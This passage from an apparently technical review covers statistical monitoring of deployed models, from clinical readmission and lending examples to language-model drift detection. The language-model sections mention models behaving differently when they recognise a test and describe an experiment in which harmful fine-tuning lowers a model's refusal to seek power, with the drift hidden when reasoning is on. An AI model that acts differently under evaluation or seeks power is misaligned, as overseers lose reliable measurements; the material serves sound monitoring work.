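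Amoukou and colleagues tried the selection step on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They trained models with some kinds of case left out, then gradually brought those cases back. The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they still found between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. After the shift, low-error cases usually made up less than 25% of those selected, though they reached 40% in some runs. Amoukou and colleagues also report high power and controlled false alarms for the full method.

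These shifts changed the mix of cases, which a monitor can detect from the inputs. If a new treatment made high-risk patients easier to predict, the assumption would fail and the monitor could raise false alarms. If errors rose among patients the second model classifies as safe, the guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would miss the change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead of predicted errors, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

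### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring avoids such assumptions by using some true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add it to Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test. A second model, such as a language model acting as a judge, predicts labels for many cases, and a small labelled sample corrects its mistakes. The estimated loss is

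η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − η × predicted loss) on labelled cases,

where η sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the judge puts the error rate at 14% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases it says 12%, but the true figure is 18%. With η = 1 the estimate is 14% + (18% − 12%) = 20%.

A bad judge makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because its average mistake cancels out. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays within the chosen limit for any judge and any type of shift. This holds if the loss has a known range, the team sets η before seeing the new data, and the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. To meet the last condition, the labelled cases have to be a random sample, and the early readmissions show that the first labels to arrive don't provide one.

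The gain depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the true error rate and the judge's estimate of it are both 20%, the judge is wrong about 10% of cases, and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. With the best η, about 0.64, the variance per label falls from 0.16 to 0.089, so the team needs 44% fewer labels for the same standard error. Detection delay falls by less, because the estimate can now fall below 0 or rise above 1 and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. With a poor judge, the effect of the wider range can cancel the gain.

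The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, and a false-alarm probability of 25%. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average loss exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues, which uses a similar approach to that of Amoukou and colleagues, raised no alarm.

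Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. The average loss passed the tolerance at step 280, and the monitor using only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530. With predicted labels and an η learned from recent data, the alarm came at step 509 for the weakest judge and step 450 for the strongest, GPT-4.1, which cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone.

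### A random sample labelled quickly

The simplest alternative is a monitor that uses only true labels, taken from a random sample of cases that someone labels quickly. It needs no second model and can detect a change that leaves the inputs untouched. In these experiments it was somewhat slower than the prediction-powered monitor, but it worked where the label-free monitor failed.

Suppose a team labels 50 random cases a day and wants an ARL of two years. A CUSUM would detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% after about 410 labelled cases, or eight days. A rise in the miss rate takes longer to detect. If 15% of cases are positive, the sample averages 7.5 positives a day, the same as the small group in the running example, so a rise from 20% to 30% takes 19 days.

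Quick labelling works only if the answer already exists. An investigator can examine a suspicious payment today, but nobody can know today whether a patient will return to hospital next week. A doctor's opinion would be another prediction. Random sampling and prediction-powered monitoring help when labels are expensive to get, or late because nobody has looked, but neither can remove the readmission model's 30-day wait.

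### Proxy alarms first, outcome alarms second

A sensible design uses proxies to decide when to investigate, then checks outcomes to decide whether anything is wrong. Solozobov similarly suggests quickly labelling a sample of recent decisions when proxies disagree.

A proxy alarm leads only to some labelling, so its limit can be loose. Suppose the proxies give one false alarm every two months, and each alarm leads to a test on a fresh random sample. A false-alarm probability of 1 in 12 per test then keeps false confirmations to an average of one every two years. At that probability, about 300 labelled cases give a 90% chance of confirming a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. Six false proxy alarms a year would require 1,800 labels, compared with 18,250 for labelling 50 cases every day.

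Since proxies miss some harmful changes entirely, the team should also label a few randomly chosen cases every day. With ten labels a day and an ARL of two years between false alarms, a CUSUM would detect the same rise in about four weeks. Its false alarms would add to those from the proxies, for a combined average of one a year.

*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates performance by matching each period's cases to similar ones in the period before, back to the labelled baseline. The method assumes that similar cases in successive periods have similar outcomes, and the possible error grows with every period. When the estimate becomes too uncertain, the method selects the least certain cases for labelling. Koebler and colleagues found that this improved their estimate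 more than random labelling did. But the least certain cases usually have a higher error rate than average, so a confirmation test should use a separate random sample.

Once outcomes are arriving normally, any of the earlier charts can serve as the outcome layer. If decisions depend on the probabilities themselves, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) offers a CUSUM for calibration. The team specifies the size, in log-odds, of the shift or stretch in the scores that it wants to detect quickly. A team that wants to cap the false-alarm probability can use Farran's PITMonitor instead.

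For the readmission model, a proxy alarm can speed up the outcome chart even though it can't lead to quick labels. The team can check the data feed straight away, then start the chart at half its limit when the first affected patients reach day 30. For one of 20 small groups, this head start cuts the time needed after day 30 from 33 days to about 19. Each unnecessary head start has roughly a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, so the team should use it only for groups whose proxies have changed.

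## When the model's decisions change the outcomes being monitored

Even an outcome that arrives on time can make monitoring results misleading if the model's own decision affected it. In the running example, the model flags patients so that they get extra follow-up and stay well, but we have assumed so far that a flag makes no difference to who returns to hospital. When follow-up keeps a flagged patient out of hospital, that patient counts as a false positive, so better follow-up makes the model look worse.

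This effect is called performativity. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced hospital deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics. Nobody can know which of the treated patients would have gone into septic shock without the antibiotics.

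A lender has a related problem, because it sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. The model rejects 300 applicants, including 70 of those 100, and the other 30 default, out of 700 accepted. Later the economy improves and only 60 applicants would default, but the model has got worse and rejects only 30 of them. The lender still sees 30 defaults among 700 loans, although the miss rate, the share of would-be defaulters the model accepts, has risen from 30% to 50%. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical version called verification bias, in which a test result affects who gets the biopsy that would confirm it.

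### How treatment distorts the counts

The table shows patients per day in the running example. The true miss rate is the share of missed patients among all those who would return without follow-up.

| Situation | Flagged patients who return | Missed patients who return | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the flags | 120 | 30 | 20% | 20% |
| Follow-up prevents half of the flagged patients' returns | 60 | 30 | 33% | 20% |
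| The model gets worse and staff stop following up | 105 | 45 | 30% | 30% |

In the second row, the model performs as well as before and helps prevent 60 readmissions a day. But a CUSUM with a baseline of 20% would raise a false alarm after less than two days of outcomes. If the hospital then adopted 33% as its baseline, the real deterioration in the third row would look like a slight improvement.

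If follow-up had kept working as before, the measured rate would have risen from 33% to 46%, and the chart would have detected the fault. As with readmissions to other hospitals, a constant bias does little harm, but a change in treatment can hide a fault.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose accuracy never changed. When the share of patients getting treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured precision was about 65% below.

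Their correction adds the prevented events back:

true miss rate = missed patients who return / (all patients who return + returns prevented).

In the second row this gives 30/(90 + 60), or 20%. To calculate the number of returns prevented, the team needs an estimate of how much the treatment helps, adjusted for everything that affects both who gets it and who returns. If that estimate is out of date, it can hide a fault. Suppose the true miss rate rises to 30% while follow-up continues but stops working. Then 150 patients return, including 45 the model missed. The team still adds 60 prevented returns to the total, so it calculates a miss rate of 45/210, or 21%.

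### Outcomes that treatment did not affect

It is simpler to chart a rate that follow-up doesn't change. Ansari and colleagues point out that if the model affects care only through its flags, the outcomes of unflagged patients remain valid. In the running example, 30 of the 750 unflagged patients return each day, or 4%, and the fault raises this to 6%. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with an ARL of two years would detect the rise after about two days of outcomes, barely slower than a chart of the true miss rate. But if staff shift follow-up visits from unflagged patients to flagged ones, the return rate among unflagged patients can rise even when the model is working properly.

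For flagged patients, the team has to rely on those who got no follow-up. Suppose staff follow up 80% of flagged patients and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each set. That leaves 50 untreated flagged patients a day, of whom 24 return, and 675 untreated unflagged patients, of whom 27 return. The miss rate among untreated patients is 27/51, or 53%, which is too high because follow-up removed most flagged patients from the data, but the return rates within the two sets are still correct, at 48% and 4%. This is why Feng and colleagues monitor performance conditional on the model's prediction, such as its precision or calibration.

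Inverse weighting, also used for late labels, can recover the miss rate itself. Dividing each count by the chance of going untreated gives 24/0.2 = 120 (a weight of 5 per patient) and 27/0.9 = 30, so the miss rate comes to 30/(120 + 30) = 20%, the correct figure. The method works only if every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated, the team knows how often, and treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise alike.

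These conditions get harder to meet as staff come to trust the model. If they start following up 96% of flagged patients, only about five untreated flagged patients return each day, and each needs a weight of 25. The estimate still averages 120, but its standard error for one day grows from 23 to 54. If the team doesn't notice the change and keeps the old weight of 5, the miss rate appears to be 56%. A lender that never accepts applicants the model rejects can't use weights, because the chance of seeing those applicants' outcomes is zero.

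### Random exceptions

A hospital can ensure it has usable data by withholding the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients. Withholding it for 2% of discharges gives 20 patients a day, three of whom return. A CUSUM of the model's miss rate on these patients would detect the rise to 30% after about 37 days of outcomes.

Without the extra follow-up, about 440 more patients a year return to hospital. The fault causes about 7.5 avoidable readmissions a day. If one such fault occurs each year, the exceptions would have to trigger the alarm nearly two months earlier to prevent more readmissions than they cause. Ansari and colleagues also object on ethical grounds, because a model that clinicians rely on becomes part of standard care.

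The case for accepting some rejected applicants at random is better for a lender. It could accept 10 of the 300 rejected applicants this way and count each of them 30 times. About two of the ten would default, which would cost the lender money, but the ten loans would provide its only direct evidence about the people it rejects.

A short experiment may be enough to find out whether a model's predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a yes-or-no test for this that intervenes on a limited number of cases, and a team can repeat it as conditions change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, lists a method called CheckerBoard, which is meant to separate drift that the model causes from other drift.

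### Risk-adjusted charts from surgery

Surgical quality control has long had to deal with a changing mix of patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, proposed a CUSUM whose scores depend on each patient's risk before the operation, p. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, the chart adds

log(2/(1 + p)) for a death and log(1/(1 + p)) for a survival.

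A patient's death adds 0.67 to the score if their risk was 2.5%, but 0.26 if it was 54%. On data from 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, a limit of 4.5 gave an average run length (ARL) of about 9,600 patients.

The same data show why adjustment matters. Trainee surgeons operated on the straightforward cases, and if serious difficulties arose, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior surgeon's. The trainees' death rate was 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart made them look much better than their colleagues. In Steiner and Woodall's (2016) simulations in *Debate*, the risk-adjusted CUSUM also performed much better than the variable life-adjusted display, a widely used surgical chart.

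A hospital can apply this chart to untreated patients, with the model's score as p, to test whether outcomes still match the scores. The chart can give false alarms if p leaves out something important. Steiner and colleagues note that their risk score omitted lung disease because surgeons could exaggerate it and make their own results look better than predicted.

A single odds ratio can also miss a fault that raises some risks and lowers others. The fault in the running example raises the risk of unflagged patients and lowers that of flagged ones, and without treatment the total stays at 150 readmissions a day.

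### The score-based CUSUM

Feng and colleagues designed a chart that can detect such opposite changes, works with an estimated baseline and allows the mix of untreated patients to vary. ("Score" here is a statistical term for the slope of the log-likelihood.) The team fits a logistic regression to the untreated patients. Its inputs, z, are a constant 1, the model's prediction and any other features that staff use in choosing treatment. For each new untreated patient, the chart calculates

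(y − p̂) × z,

where y is the outcome, 0 or 1, and p̂ is the risk from a regression fitted only to earlier patients. With z = (1, 0.2) and p̂ = 0.2, a patient who has the event contributes (0.8, 0.16), and one who doesn't contributes (−0.2, −0.04). The contributions average zero as long as nothing changes.

The chart adds up the contributions from every possible change point to the present. It then takes the absolute values of the components of each sum, adds them together and keeps the largest total. (This version looks for changes in log-odds. For changes in percentage points, the team divides each contribution by p̂ × (1 − p̂).)

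The team sets the alarm limits by simulation. It chooses a total chance of a false alarm over a fixed period, such as 10%, and divides it evenly among the checks. It then keeps the real patients' inputs, draws thousands of alternative sets of outcomes from the fitted baseline, and calculates the chart for each set, allowing for error in the baseline estimate. At each check, the team sets the limit so that the permitted share of simulated charts exceeds it, then leaves those charts out of later checks. With a 10% total and 600 patients in batches of ten, each of the 60 checks has a permitted share of 0.17%. Feng and colleagues want at least five simulated charts to cross the limit at each check, which here takes 3,000 simulations.

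Because the simulations use the real patients' inputs, the limits adapt when a different mix of patients goes untreated. The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate, and false alarms exceeded the target in simulations with a small baseline sample. The guarantee also covers a fixed period, so it doesn't give an ARL.

Either of two assumptions justifies using untreated patients alone. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same inputs, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The untreated patients' outcomes then show what would have happened to everyone with those inputs if no one had been treated.

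The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows staff to use information that the team doesn't have. Suppose they follow up the flagged patients who look sickest, so untreated flagged patients return at a rate of 30% instead of 48%. If the fault lowers the rate for all flagged patients by six points, to 42%, the untreated rate also falls by six points, to 24%. The 18-point bias cancels out of the change if it stays constant. The team must measure the change in percentage points, because the bias is constant only on that scale. Under either assumption, the share of patients who get treatment can vary over time.

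### When clinicians trust the model more

Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of trust, with a fault that was largest among the patients with the highest predicted risk. At the middle level, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. At the highest level, a patient with a 75% predicted risk went untreated about once in 730 cases. Greater trust made detection slower. The score-based CUSUM was clearly the most powerful method at low and medium trust, and about as powerful as a Bayesian monitor at high trust. A CUSUM with inverse weights had no power at high trust, even though it used the true treatment probabilities.

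Trust in the model weakened monitoring much less when the fault also affected low-risk patients, nearly all of whom go untreated. In an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) conclude that a team should consider in advance which patients a fault is likely to affect. If those patients almost always get treatment, passive monitoring may not be enough.

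The 2024 paper also tested a violation of the assumption that selection bias stays constant over time. When staff began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the fault occurred, power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this timing unlikely, because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But a single cause, such as a new treatment guideline, could change patients' risks and doctors' choices on the same day.

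### Nausea after surgery during the pandemic

The real-data test used records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Feng and colleagues trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients counted as treated if they got at least two anti-nausea drugs. The first 200 patients after the training period provided the baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 20%.

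The alarm came in late 2020, after the chart had been rising since May. Feng and colleagues suggest several causes, including a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of the virus on patients' health and a change in how the department gave anti-nausea drugs. The last is a problem for the method because, if doctors changed how they chose who got two drugs, the untreated group may have changed in ways the model's score doesn't capture. The chart could then rise without any change in the underlying risk. The test shows that the method can run on hospital data, but nobody knows whether the alarm was correct.

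When they retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the calibration chart raised no alarm, and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, so a model can be of little use without triggering an alarm on the chart.

### Six monitors for a readmission model

In a case study, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared ways to monitor a model that predicts readmission with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. They combined three monitoring criteria with two sources of data. Clinicians chose who got an appointment in the first source, while appointments in the second were assigned at random, with known probabilities that favoured the model's recommendation.

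| Criterion | Needed if clinicians choose | Needed if chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct predictions, among flagged and unflagged patients separately | Exchangeability, some patients of every kind under each option, a study of treatment patterns | Some patients of every kind under each option |
| The same shares within chosen subgroups | The same, plus a level for each subgroup | The same, plus a level for each subgroup |
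| No over-confident risk predictions in any subgroup | Exchangeability | No extra assumption |

The simulated change came at patient 500. Its 12 versions varied in size, in which patients were affected and in whether the change applied with or without an appointment. All six monitors had limits designed to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The paper shows the delays as curves and doesn't give averages.

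The check for over-confidence was consistently the fastest, and its delay was similar with both sources of data. The other two criteria need inverse weights, and which of them was faster depended on how many patients the change affected and whether those patients formed a known subgroup. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because it left fewer such patients to observe.

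A seventh monitor ignored the effect of treatment. It was fastest when the change affected everyone, but only because the measured precision had already dropped when the model went into use. It was among the slowest in other versions.

The fastest monitor's lead deserves some caution because the simulated change moved true risks towards 50%, creating the kind of over-confidence that this monitor is designed to detect. However, Feng and colleagues set limits that made the other two criteria more sensitive than usual. They consider the over-confidence check with clinicians' own choices a reasonable option for this model, though the model may need recalibrating first. Otherwise, an alarm could mean only that the model was never well calibrated in some small subgroup.

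### Fairness gaps when groups are treated at different rates

Unequal treatment also distorts the equal-opportunity gap. Suppose follow-up reaches every flagged patient in group A but only half of those in group B, perhaps because the others lack transport. Follow-up then prevents half of the returns among flagged patients in group A and a quarter in group B. Each row of the table starts with 150 patients who would return without follow-up.

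| Group | Flagged patients who return | Missed patients who return | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 33% | 20% |
| B, model equally good | 90 | 30 | 25% | 20% |
| B, model worse | 82 | 41 | 33% | 27% |

When the model is equally good for both groups, the measured gap is eight points, which suggests that the model fails group A even though that group gets more care. The measured gap disappears when the model is worse for group B.

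The hospital can correct each group's miss rate with Ansari and colleagues' formula, using that group's own follow-up rate and treatment effect. It can also chart the return rate among unflagged patients in each group. In the small group, a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 22 days of outcomes to detect. This chart should compare each group with its own baseline, because groups with equal miss rates can have different return rates among unflagged patients if their readmission rates differ.

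Flagged patients in a small group are harder to monitor. The group has about 12 a day, and if staff follow up 80% of them, only two or three go untreated. Feng and colleagues suggest giving less weight to subgroups in which nearly everyone gets the same treatment, or leaving them out. This reduces noise, but a fault in those groups could then go unnoticed.

The hospital should also chart the share of flagged patients in each group who get follow-up, which is known long before the outcomes are. If that share falls in one group, the fall is a harm in itself and a sign that the measured gap may soon change even if the model hasn't.

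## Monitoring the behaviour of language models

Most of a language model's answers never have a true outcome to compare them with. A team has to turn each answer into a number before it can monitor the model.

### From text to a stream

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats each exchange as a record of the prompt, the response and any feedback. The team calculates a score from each record and charts the scores. The table lists common scores.

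| Score | Where it comes from | What can move it when the model is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or error rate | A person or a simple rule marks each answer | Users ask for different things |
| Rating | A second language model, the judge, grades each answer | The judge changes |
| Embedding | A separate model turns the answer into a few hundred numbers that reflect its meaning | Users raise new topics |
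| Token probabilities | The provider reports how likely various tokens (words or parts of words) were to come next | The provider's hardware or workload changes |

Xie warns that exchanges within a conversation depend on each other. A user who gets a refusal and rephrases the request four times can add five refusals to the stream. It is safer to chart one score per conversation, or to set the alarm limit by resampling whole conversations from the baseline.

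### Probes and live traffic

A team can score live traffic or send the model a fixed set of test prompts, called probes. In live traffic, changes in users' requests look like changes in the model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of all others. If the share of harmful requests rises from 2% to 5%, the overall refusal rate nearly doubles, from 2.8% to 5.5%, even though the model has not changed.

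Probes avoid this problem and are also more precise. Suppose there are 200 probes, and the model refuses half of them 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The refusal rate is 50%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A random sample of live requests with the same refusal rate would have to be about five times as large to be as precise, because the mix of requests would also vary.

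However, probes detect only changes in the behaviour they cover, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had two judge models rate how much his probes looked like tests, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Responses to the most test-like probes changed no less than responses to the others, but he didn't test a model that hides a change on purpose. He suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use. A team that monitors both probes and live traffic can also compare the two. If only the live-traffic monitor raises an alarm, either the users have changed or the model has changed in a way the probes don't cover.

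### Silent changes in commercial models

Most teams use commercial models through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns answers. The provider can change the model behind the endpoint without notice.

To look for such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, because other users' requests and the provider's hardware affect the calculation. In tests on small open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

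They then followed 189 endpoints hourly for over four months. For each token, they compared the average log probability in the latest 24 samples with that in the previous 24, then averaged the absolute differences across tokens. They recorded a change if the result was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the four providers they asked did not reply, and the other two would not give details, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

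Without an assumption about the statistic's distribution, a limit of 12 standard deviations could allow one false alarm every six days on each endpoint. If the statistic were normally distributed, a limit of five would have given only about a one-in-ten chance of any false alarm in the study's roughly 375,000 hourly checks. The standard deviation is also unreliable because it is calculated from the last 100 hourly results, which overlap so much that they contain only a few independent measurements.

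Even if all 37 alarms were false, the false alarm rate would be about one per endpoint every 14 months. That might suit a team that relies on one endpoint, but at that rate someone watching all 189 would get a false alarm about every two days.

The limit probably missed many changes. A difference of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, and the tests that detected a single training step had no such minimum. Gradual changes are also hard to detect by comparing one day with the next. If a provider moved a tenth of its traffic to a new model each day, the daily difference would be about a tenth of the full change. The study found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, but this is weak evidence of stability because it is compatible with up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint a year.

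Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's output in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. With random sampling turned off, a model normally starts its answer to a prompt with the same token every time, but on these prompts it alternates. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer.

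One study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five prompts and three samples per prompt each day. It measured the total variation distance between each day's samples and 50 reference samples. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The study counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced one of these models with an entirely different one.

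The four-day rule makes false alarms from sampling noise very unlikely. If two tokens are evenly tied and nothing changes, the distance averages 0.25. But the limit is too high to catch many of the small changes the method is meant to detect. If the model starts always giving one of the two tokens, the distance is 0.5, exactly the limit. If the reference shares were 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.4 when the model always gives the more common token and 0.6 when it always gives the other. About half of such changes would therefore go uncounted.

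The rule would also miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, a fault would affect only two or three of the method's 15 daily requests.

Both studies show that cheap probes can detect large changes, but neither study's alarm limit has a known average run length (ARL). A team could set a limit with a known ARL by running the same probes on an open-weight model that it hosts itself and never changes, though a commercial endpoint may be noisier than that model.

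### Betting on a learned guess about the change

E-detectors have a guaranteed ARL, but the ones described so far need someone to choose the metric in advance. With text or images, it is hard to know what will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to bet on as the data arrive:

1. Before monitoring, the team sets aside a calibration set of outputs from the baseline period. The experiments used 30.
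2. Before each new output, the method finds the most likely change point in the stream so far. It trains a classifier to tell the outputs after that point from those before it.
3. The classifier scores the new output between 0 and 1. The return, r, is this score minus the average score of the calibration set.
4. The bettor's total wealth becomes (previous total + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × r), and the alarm comes when it reaches the chosen ARL.

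Suppose the classifier has learned that recent restaurant reviews mention atmosphere more often. It gives the next review a score of 0.9, and the calibration reviews average 0.5, so the return is 0.4. If half the total is bet, a total of 10 becomes 10 × 1.2 = 12. If nothing has changed, new reviews score the same on average as calibration reviews, so the bets gain nothing on average, even if the classifier is wrong. This holds only if the classifier is fixed before the new review arrives and is never trained on the calibration set.

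The classifier can use embeddings or the answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes. Zhou and colleagues tried both on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor detected the change faster than any other practical method, and only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true change. It learned to use the question of whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor was slow even though its designers had described the right change in words, because their description matched the change in the embeddings poorly.

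In one stream of bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. An average of the embedding and question-based e-detectors detected both changes fastest, followed by the question-based e-detector alone.

The clinical test used notes that an AI scribe drafted and clinicians edited in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe's vendor had updated its model in February 2026, and the researchers built test streams from notes written in the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, and this time the embedding monitor and the average of the two detectors were the fastest. The update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, which a few yes-or-no questions captured less well than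 embeddings did.

The answers to the questions also helped explain the alarm. For questions about unneeded content, such as whether the clinician had removed redundant text, the answer was "yes" for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. The rheumatologists also reported better drafts, so the monitor had detected an improvement. The test shows that the method can find a real change in clinical text, but it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for a live deployment, because the researchers knew the date of the update and resampled the notes.

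The ARL guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. On simulated data without a change, 30 calibration outputs were enough to keep the ARL at or above its target, but 10 were too few when the target was 10,000.

But the ARL is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a team has only one. Suppose the classifier has stopped changing and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.22. With 30 calibration outputs, about one calibration set in six has an average at least 0.04 too low. Every bet then gains 2% on average although nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, the total would reach a limit of 100,000 after about 500 outputs. The problem is much smaller for the short ARLs in these experiments, and a classifier that keeps changing reduces it further. A team that wants an ARL of years should use thousands of calibration outputs.

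### The largest drift a test could have missed

Kaplan's instrument compares a model before and after a change. He uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. For each of two tendencies, he wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, and a classifier model labelled every answer as aligned or not. For a third tendency, he used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

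To create drift of known strength, he fine-tuned (trained further) a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct answers. It shows the percentage-point change in how often the model declined to seek more resources or power than its task needed.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
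|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | −1 | −15 |
| 75% | −1 | −30 |
| 90% | −9 | −36 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 |

When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed almost none of the drift until 90% of the training data was harmful. A team that ran its probes only with reasoning on would have missed how much less aligned the model became when someone turned reasoning off to save money.

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift, which makes a result of "no change" easier to judge. This is the smallest change that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, and it is the counterpart of the smallest detectable gap between groups. It was about 3 points for the 75% model with reasoning on, and about 8 points for the 25% model with reasoning off, when answers varied more. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would barely reduce it,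 because most of the noise came from the tested model.

The other figure is the equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the 75% model with reasoning on, it was ±3 points. The bound covers only the setting he tested, and even there it is somewhat too narrow, because the comparisons used different servers and readings of the unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. A drift of as much as 6 points might therefore have gone unnoticed.

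The instrument is a single before-and-after test, so repeating it creates the same problem as daily significance tests. A team that tested three tendencies every week at the 5% level would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. For an ARL of two years, each test would need a level of about 0.3%, which would raise the minimum detectable drift from 3.2 points to about 4.3. Accumulating the weekly results in a CUSUM would detect smaller lasting changes.

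### One conversation is too short

Changes within a single conversation are much harder to detect. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models conversations of 100 turns. In each turn the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with one exact answer. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. In GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, so a monitor that treated consistent wording as a sign of quality would have reported an improvement.

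This collapse began at the first turn, so it left no stable baseline. To test change detectors more fairly, Şenol supplied the correct state of the warehouse at each turn, which kept accuracy high, and made the questions harder at scheduled points. He tuned the detectors on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM of accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning detected 11 and 16 respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a scheduled change.

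The design caused part of this failure. The CUSUM used an average over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changes in each model. However, the limit Şenol had set on GPT-4o-mini still did not transfer. It gave no false alarms on that model but gave them in 3 of 12 conversations on Llama.

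The main difficulty is that 100 answers are very little data. In Şenol's simulations, monitoring a single conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy within 33 turns only if the drop was about 50 percentage points, but the real drops were 10 to 30 points.

Pooling conversations makes much smaller drops detectable. The smallest detectable drop was about 20 points with six conversations and about 10 with 18. The interface probes and the scribe monitor already had this advantage because they combined data from many requests or patients. Şenol's results are therefore a reason to monitor across conversations and to set limits separately for each model, but they are not strong evidence against change detection for language models in general.

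### When the judge changes

A judge model is often a commercial model too, and its provider can change it without notice. Suppose a judge marks 10% of answers as wrong, and a new version marks 15% of similar answers as wrong. A CUSUM with an ARL of 10,000 answers would raise an alarm after about 310, just as if the monitored model had got worse. A more lenient version of the judge could hide a real decline. Zhou and colleagues warn that any change in the language model that answers their yes-or-no questions breaks the ARL guarantee.

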